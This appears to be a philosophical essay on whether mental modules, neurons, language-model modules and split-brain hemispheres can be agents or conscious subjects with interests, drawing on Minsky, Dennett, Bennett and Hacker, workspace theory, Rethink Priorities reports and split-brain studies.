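In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky presents an influential theory of mind that tries to explain how intelligence could come from things that have none. He calls the parts of the mind agents, but he means almost the opposite of what the word suggests. In the prologue, quoted in *The Society of the Mind* (Durusau, 2013), he builds a mind from small, mindless parts and says that each agent does only simple things that need no thought. These agents are about as complex as a short subroutine in a program. They would fail most tests of agency, and Minsky could have called them parts with little loss to his theory.

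Dennett's homunculi end up equally simple, and how they get there answers part of Eby's charge. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions first divides the work among parts such as an evaluator, a rememberer and an overseer. These parts are still little people, so nothing has been explained yet. The programmer then divides each part into less clever ones, and repeats this until the parts only have to pick the larger of two numbers. Dividing a mind into agents is a real reduction if every division leaves each agent with less to do. Eby is right about any theory that stops at the first division, including a therapy that goes no further than talking to a six-year-old part.

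In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) kept the basic idea but withdrew the picture of an orderly committee. He observed that the needs of a computer's parts have almost nothing to do with how well they perform. Every circuit gets enough power, and even when programs bid for processing time, the result is "an orderly queue, not a struggle for life." He now thought that neurons do struggle, because they need energy and raw materials, as their single-celled ancestors did. He proposed that they compete for rewards such as dopamine, which they in effect exchange for more influence in their networks. He wrote that he had stopped dividing the homunculi at least one step too early, because the smallest ones turned out to have needs. He did not think this made them conscious in any rich sense, since otherwise athlete's foot would be conscious too.

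If Dennett is right, agency does not decrease steadily from a person down to their parts. A neuron comes closer to Barandiaran's standard than a module does, because a neuron is a living cell that maintains itself, while a module may have no clear boundary and may share its neurons with other modules. But agent-like neurons would not make the module an agent. A neuron in the visual cortex may need glucose while its module detects edges, and the neurons' needs for glucose do not add up to a goal of detecting edges.

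The proposal also needs more evidence. In *dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, an online discussion, one participant doubts that any mechanism would lead neurons to seek rewards at the expense of the whole system. Another suggests that, because many neurons die early in life, the survivors may be those whose activity helped them survive, but calls this highly speculative. Dennett said that neurons were still good team players, and did not claim that they harm the whole. That makes the idea more plausible but also harder to test, because a neuron that competes for the good of the whole behaves much like one that just performs its function.

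### A person's powers and a brain's parts

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that much of this discussion starts from a confusion. They say that a person can decide, believe or want something, but that it makes no sense to say so of a brain or a part of one. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. *Do Brains Think?* traces the objection to Wittgenstein, who held that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be blind, be conscious or unconscious. It also quotes Aristotle's suggestion that we say the man learns or thinks in virtue of his soul, not that the soul does. Bennett and Hacker allow some exceptions, such as saying that a leg hurts or a head itches.

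Bennett and Hacker's targets include Dennett. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) explains that Dennett applies the intentional stance to the brain and ascribes simpler and simpler psychological attributes to its parts. Dennett's reply, quoted in Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?*, is that this way of speaking may be "precisely the enabling move" that shows how mechanical parts can make up a whole person. *The Nonsense View*, a chapter that defends taking such language literally, argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards. There is a good reason to agree, because if the meaning of a word depends on how people use it, then neuroscientists who consistently say that a circuit "decides", and who can say what would count against that claim, have given the word a use.

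The new use still differs from the old one. When an accumulator reaches its threshold, a neuroscientist may say that it has decided, but it has not considered its reasons and cannot regret the result. Bennett and Hacker's warning is useful here, because someone who forgets this difference may infer that the accumulator wanted to win. But the argument about modules does not need the disputed words. Kenton's group proposed testing whether a system's rule changes when its output has different effects, and a part of a brain can pass or fail that test. Bennett and Hacker could accept the result and still refuse to say that the part wants anything.

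### Four kinds of module

The answer depends on the kind of module. The table covers an edge detector in the visual cortex, a threat detector that raises the heart rate and draws the eyes towards danger, a learned habit like the confuser, and a language-model module such as the Critic in Shang's design.

| Test | Edge detector | Threat detector | Learned habit | Language-model module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
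| Its actions affect what it senses later | Barely | Yes, by moving the eyes | Yes, by removing the discomfort | Only if later inputs reflect its output |
| A goal describes it better than a rule | No | About equally well | Usually not | Often |
| Its rule changes when its effects change | No | Not shown | Yes, but a general learner may change it | Possibly, if it receives information about the effects |
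| Its goals come from its own organisation | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| Verdict | Not an agent | Agent-like, as a thermostat is | Agent-like, and part of an agent together with the learner | Potentially the most agent-like of the four |

An edge detector may adjust to the images it receives, especially early in life, but that is different from adjusting to the consequences of its responses. To test whether it does the latter, an experimenter would have to make its usual response to an edge unhelpful to the rest of the brain and see whether the response changed. Workspace theory does not require that it would.

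The threat detector is a harder case because it does learn. But its learning is Pavlovian, so it doesn't depend on whether the detector's reaction helps. Suppose the detector has learned to react to a face that comes before a burst of noise by triggering a racing heart and a sideways glance, and these reactions begin to make the noise more likely. An agent that wanted to avoid the noise would learn not to react. If the detector kept reacting and another system had to suppress the reaction, that other system would be the one adapting.

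Whether the habit is an agent depends on what we count as part of it. The confuser's rule alone is no more an agent than a reflex is. The rule together with the system that learns from relief passes Kenton's test, because it would stop producing confusion if confusion stopped helping. But that larger system also includes the person's other habits, and perhaps most of what we mean by the person. The self-control example fits Barandiaran's suggestion that a habit might sustain itself, since the habit removed the evidence that would have ended it. But the case is doubtful, because the habit does not regulate anything in order to survive.

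A language-model module might adapt without any change to its weights, because it can respond to a description of what its output now does. An experimenter could tell Shang's Critic that the module choosing between thoughts now prefers those with low scores. If the Critic reversed its scores so that the thoughts it had favoured would still win, it would be choosing its output for the sake of an effect. If it kept the old scale, it would only be applying a marking rule. The experimenter would have to word the message so that it did not amount to an instruction to reverse the scores. Even then, a reversal would leave open where the goal came from, because the Critic's instructions tell it to judge the thoughts. Shang reported no such test, and a positive result would not carry over to brain modules, which cannot read a message about the consequences of their output.

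## Whether a module could have experiences or interests

A module can act like an agent without feeling anything. In workspace theory, a module's state is unconscious until it is broadcast, and the broadcast makes it part of the person's experience, not the module's. If a habit of becoming confused adapts to bring relief, for example, only the person feels the relief.

An octopus arm can react to harm without clear signs that it experiences anything. In a 1963 experiment, severed arms still moved away from a pinprick. The philosopher Joe Gottlieb examined such evidence for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals. He pointed out that when people have a completely severed spinal cord, their legs also pull back from things the people cannot feel, and he found no evidence that an arm has a workspace. He estimated a 2.5 per cent probability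 that an octopus normally contains up to nine subjects whose lives can go well or badly, one for the brain and one for each arm.

### A workspace inside a module

The exception would be a module with a workspace of its own. Baars allowed modules to contain smaller modules, and these might broadcast to one another without affecting the rest of the brain. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, a 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, call this "local" broadcasting. Applied to workspace theory, the argument they examine runs roughly as follows:

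1. Broadcasting a state to a system's modules makes the state phenomenally conscious.
2. Some modules broadcast states to smaller modules inside them.
3. A system that would be conscious in isolation is still conscious as part of a larger one.
4. So some modules have conscious states that the person cannot report.

A further step is to assign those states to a second subject, on the grounds that one subject's experiences must be accessible to each other. Fischer and colleagues accept this step for the sake of argument but call it controversial. The experiments also don't establish the first premise, because they mainly concern access.

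Nobody has shown that the second premise is true of a brain module. The GNW's workspace depends on long fibres between distant regions, which a local circuit lacks. A workspace also needs competing modules and a medium that reaches them all, so a feedback loop that gives the circuit two stable states is not enough. The premise is easier to defend for software. If the J-space that Gurnee and colleagues found is a workspace, a program like Shang's, whose modules are language models, could have workspaces within a workspace.

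Workspace theory sets no minimum amount of content or number of modules, so the objection that an inner workspace would hold too little to be conscious adds a requirement to the theory. A better objection, which follows from the theory's definition of access, is that a broadcast among the parts of an edge detector makes nothing available for reasoning or voluntary action. But this would not exclude a module complex enough to remember and reason for itself.

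The lack of a report is a weaker objection, because Baars treated reports only as evidence of consciousness. According to Fischer and colleagues, the significance of a missing report depends on what workspace theory is meant to explain. If the theory only identifies the brain activity that accompanies people's reports of experience, it has no implications for parts that cannot report. If it tries to say what experience is, it does have implications for those parts, but it then goes well beyond its evidence and deserves less confidence.

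A rule that only the largest workspace counts would block the argument completely. The theory does not explain why a broadcast to all of a brain's modules should produce experience when a broadcast to some of them does not, though the word "global" may suggest such a rule. The rule also has a strange consequence in Block's thought experiment, where the people of China use radios to play the part of neurons and together run a human mind for an hour. If that mind had a workspace, the rule would make a billion people unconscious for the hour, although their own brains were working normally.

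IIT, the GNW's rival in the Cogitate experiment, has a comparable rule. It places a conscious subject wherever its measure of integration reaches a local maximum, so a tightly connected brain has one subject and its parts have none (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, *Split-Brain*, 2020). By contrast, Blackmon argues in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (2016) that if having a mind depends only on a thing's intrinsic physical properties, and not on what it is connected to, then an ordinary brain hosts many minds at once.

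Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, compared a workspace to a village radio station, which chooses among the news that residents phone in and broadcasts it to them all. He added the condition that a workspace makes a subject only if its modules share one body, from which they perceive the world and which they all serve. This excludes the village, whose residents have separate bodies. It less clearly excludes a workspace inside a visual module, which depends on the same eyes and serves the same body as the rest of the brain.

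### Counting hidden subjects

Fischer and colleagues wanted to know whether hidden subjects should affect how donors divide their money between people and animals. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million. If the number of subjects grows with the number of neurons, and they all suffer when the main subject does, a human in pain might contain about 400 times as much pain as a chicken. Uncertainty reduces this figure:

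expected subjects = p × N + (1 − p) × 1

Here N is the number of conscious subsystems if the hypothesis is true, and p is the probability that it is. If it is false, the brain has one subject. For illustration, Fischer and colleagues tried several values:

| Neurons per subsystem | p | Expected subjects, human | Expected subjects, chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 17 | 1 |
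| 10,000 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 | 1,076 | About 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 68,801 | 177 |

In the second row, a probability of about 1 in 8,000 still gives more than a thousand expected subjects, because N is 8.6 million. N is also hard to justify. The calculation assumes that the brain divides into pieces that do not overlap, and the philosopher Luke Roelofs objected that nothing supports this. Without that assumption, there may be no definite number of subjects to put into the formula. Shanahan similarly doubted that there is a definite number of modules.

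Fischer and colleagues think the true probability is very low, mainly because a piece of brain with as many neurons as an animal doesn't necessarily work like that animal's brain. A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons, and its brain evolved to keep the whole fly alive, whereas a piece of human cortex with that many neurons evolved to contribute a little to a person's behaviour. The extra neurons in a human brain are more likely to provide finer perception or a wider broadcast than to form thousands of copies of whatever produces experience. Some functions that may be necessary for experience, such as selective attention, also act as bottlenecks, so a brain is unlikely to contain thousands of them.

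Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on the hypothesis. Even if it were true, chickens would have hidden subjects too, which keeps the human-to-chicken ratio below 400. They cite estimates, which they did not check, that campaigns for better treatment of hens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities if human and chicken welfare count equally. Even a tenth of that would exceed 400. If small pieces of brain can be subjects, it is also more likely that mites and ants are conscious, and these animals are so numerous that they could dominate the calculation. No current experiment could detect a hidden subject, so any probability assigned to the hypothesis is fragile, and they recommend research and caution.

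### Split brains

A hemisphere is a much better candidate for a second subject than a piece of cortex the size of a fly's brain. Roelofs notes that we don't need a theory to know a hemisphere can be conscious alone, because people can remain conscious after surgeons remove the other one. It is still an open question whether a hemisphere is a separate subject while both are present.

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which joins the hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left one usually controls speech. In the classic tests, patients say they saw nothing on the left but can pick out the matching object with their left hand. After the word "Texas" appeared on his left, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but could not say why.

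The GNW seems to imply that such a patient has two workspaces, side by side rather than one inside the other, because each hemisphere keeps its own prefrontal hub. Cutting the long fibres could turn one workspace into two, so there need not have been two subjects before the operation. Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* gives a similar account for IIT, with two smaller conscious systems replacing the original one.

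Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this view in *Split brain* (2017). As expected, their two patients could not compare stimuli on opposite sides of the visual field. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in view, and reported its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words, even when they were confident. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

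Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) replied in *Unifying control over the body* that two conscious hemispheres could produce the same behaviour. One hemisphere might inform the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face (cross-cueing). Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, and information can cross through deeper structures that surgery leaves intact. An earlier patient, LB, could name digits from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen, but he took longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until a number "stood out". Pinto's group had not reported response times for spoken answers, so they could have missed a similar delay.

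Volz and colleagues also cite a search task that split-brain patients did about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, while other people were no faster. They take this as evidence of two streams of consciousness. But unconscious modules also work in parallel, so the result is stronger evidence of two independent searches than of two conscious subjects.

In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues tested a patient called DDC. When two shapes appeared together on opposite sides of his visual field, he did no better than chance at judging whether they matched, yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of trials. When both shapes were on one side, he did better than chance but was highly confident on only 21 per cent. In another task, he saw a circle or a square, followed by either a question mark, which meant he should name the shape,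 or an X, which meant he should ignore it. When the shape and the question mark appeared on opposite sides, he named the shape correctly on 69 per cent of trials. Pinto and colleagues concluded that automatic processing is divided in such patients but deliberate, conscious processing is unified.

That conclusion relies heavily on the second task, which had at most 48 trials of this kind. DDC did score above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the shapes, but when both items were on the same side he scored only 59 per cent, which is not clearly better than guessing. Choosing between two shapes also takes only one bit of information, about as much as Pinto and colleagues think cross-cueing could carry. They consider cross-cueing unlikely because a patient would notice using it.

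*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports the classic division in three patients whose callosum surgeons had cut completely. One of them, TJ, located a touch on the same hand in 26 of 26 trials, but could show the matching place on her other hand in only 4 of 30. When she held an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there. A fourth patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of his callosum and showed no division on any task. A small remaining part of the callosum may therefore be enough to keep one workspace. However, BT had had almost six years to adapt and the others less than three, and many tests had only a few trials.

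Together, the results fit two workspaces joined by a narrow link better than one intact workspace. Information about location crosses fairly easily, but patients usually cannot compare shapes across the two sides. A normal broadcast should make both location and shape available. Pinto's patients had lived with their divided brains for many years, so they may have learned to use the link better than TJ had.

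Whether two workspaces make two subjects depends on how access relates to experience. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that they do, because a split-brain patient cannot report or use the two hemispheres' experiences together. Gottlieb calls the inference from divided access to divided experience highly contentious, and puts the probability of more than one subject at 10 per cent or less. A workspace theorist who equates experience with broadcast would find it hard to reject that inference. On Lamme's theory, which separates experience from access, one person could have both hemispheres' experiences without being able to report or use them together.

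De Haan and colleagues, who include supporters of both views, concluded that the evidence is not yet enough to tell whether there is one subject or two. They also consider intermediate answers, such as two subjects who share some of their experiences. They propose asking a patient to choose silently among four options by imagining a different activity for each, then reading each hemisphere's choice from a brain scan. Two independent choosers would agree about a quarter of the time. Frequent agreement would be harder to interpret, because two subjects with the same past might prefer the same options.

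### Interests without experience

Fischer's group and Gottlieb both assume that only conscious states that feel good or bad can make a life go better or worse. If so, a module without experience has no interests, however well it pursues a goal. Even a conscious module would have no interests if its states felt neither good nor bad.

On some other theories of welfare, getting what one wants is good in itself, so a system with real desires could gain or lose without feeling anything. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued that agency without feeling could be enough for moral standing. But even on this view, most brain modules are poor candidates, because a simple rule explains their behaviour as well as a desire does. If a habit's apparent goal counted morally, a person who gave up biting their nails would be harming the habit. A language-model module is a harder case, because a goal often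 describes its behaviour better than a simple rule does.

Sotala defends the therapeutic advice to treat parts of the mind as if they were persons. This advice is good if it helps people, whether or not the parts have interests. Someone may speak kindly to an inner critic for their own benefit without owing the critic anything, and feeling better afterwards is not evidence that the critic felt the kindness.
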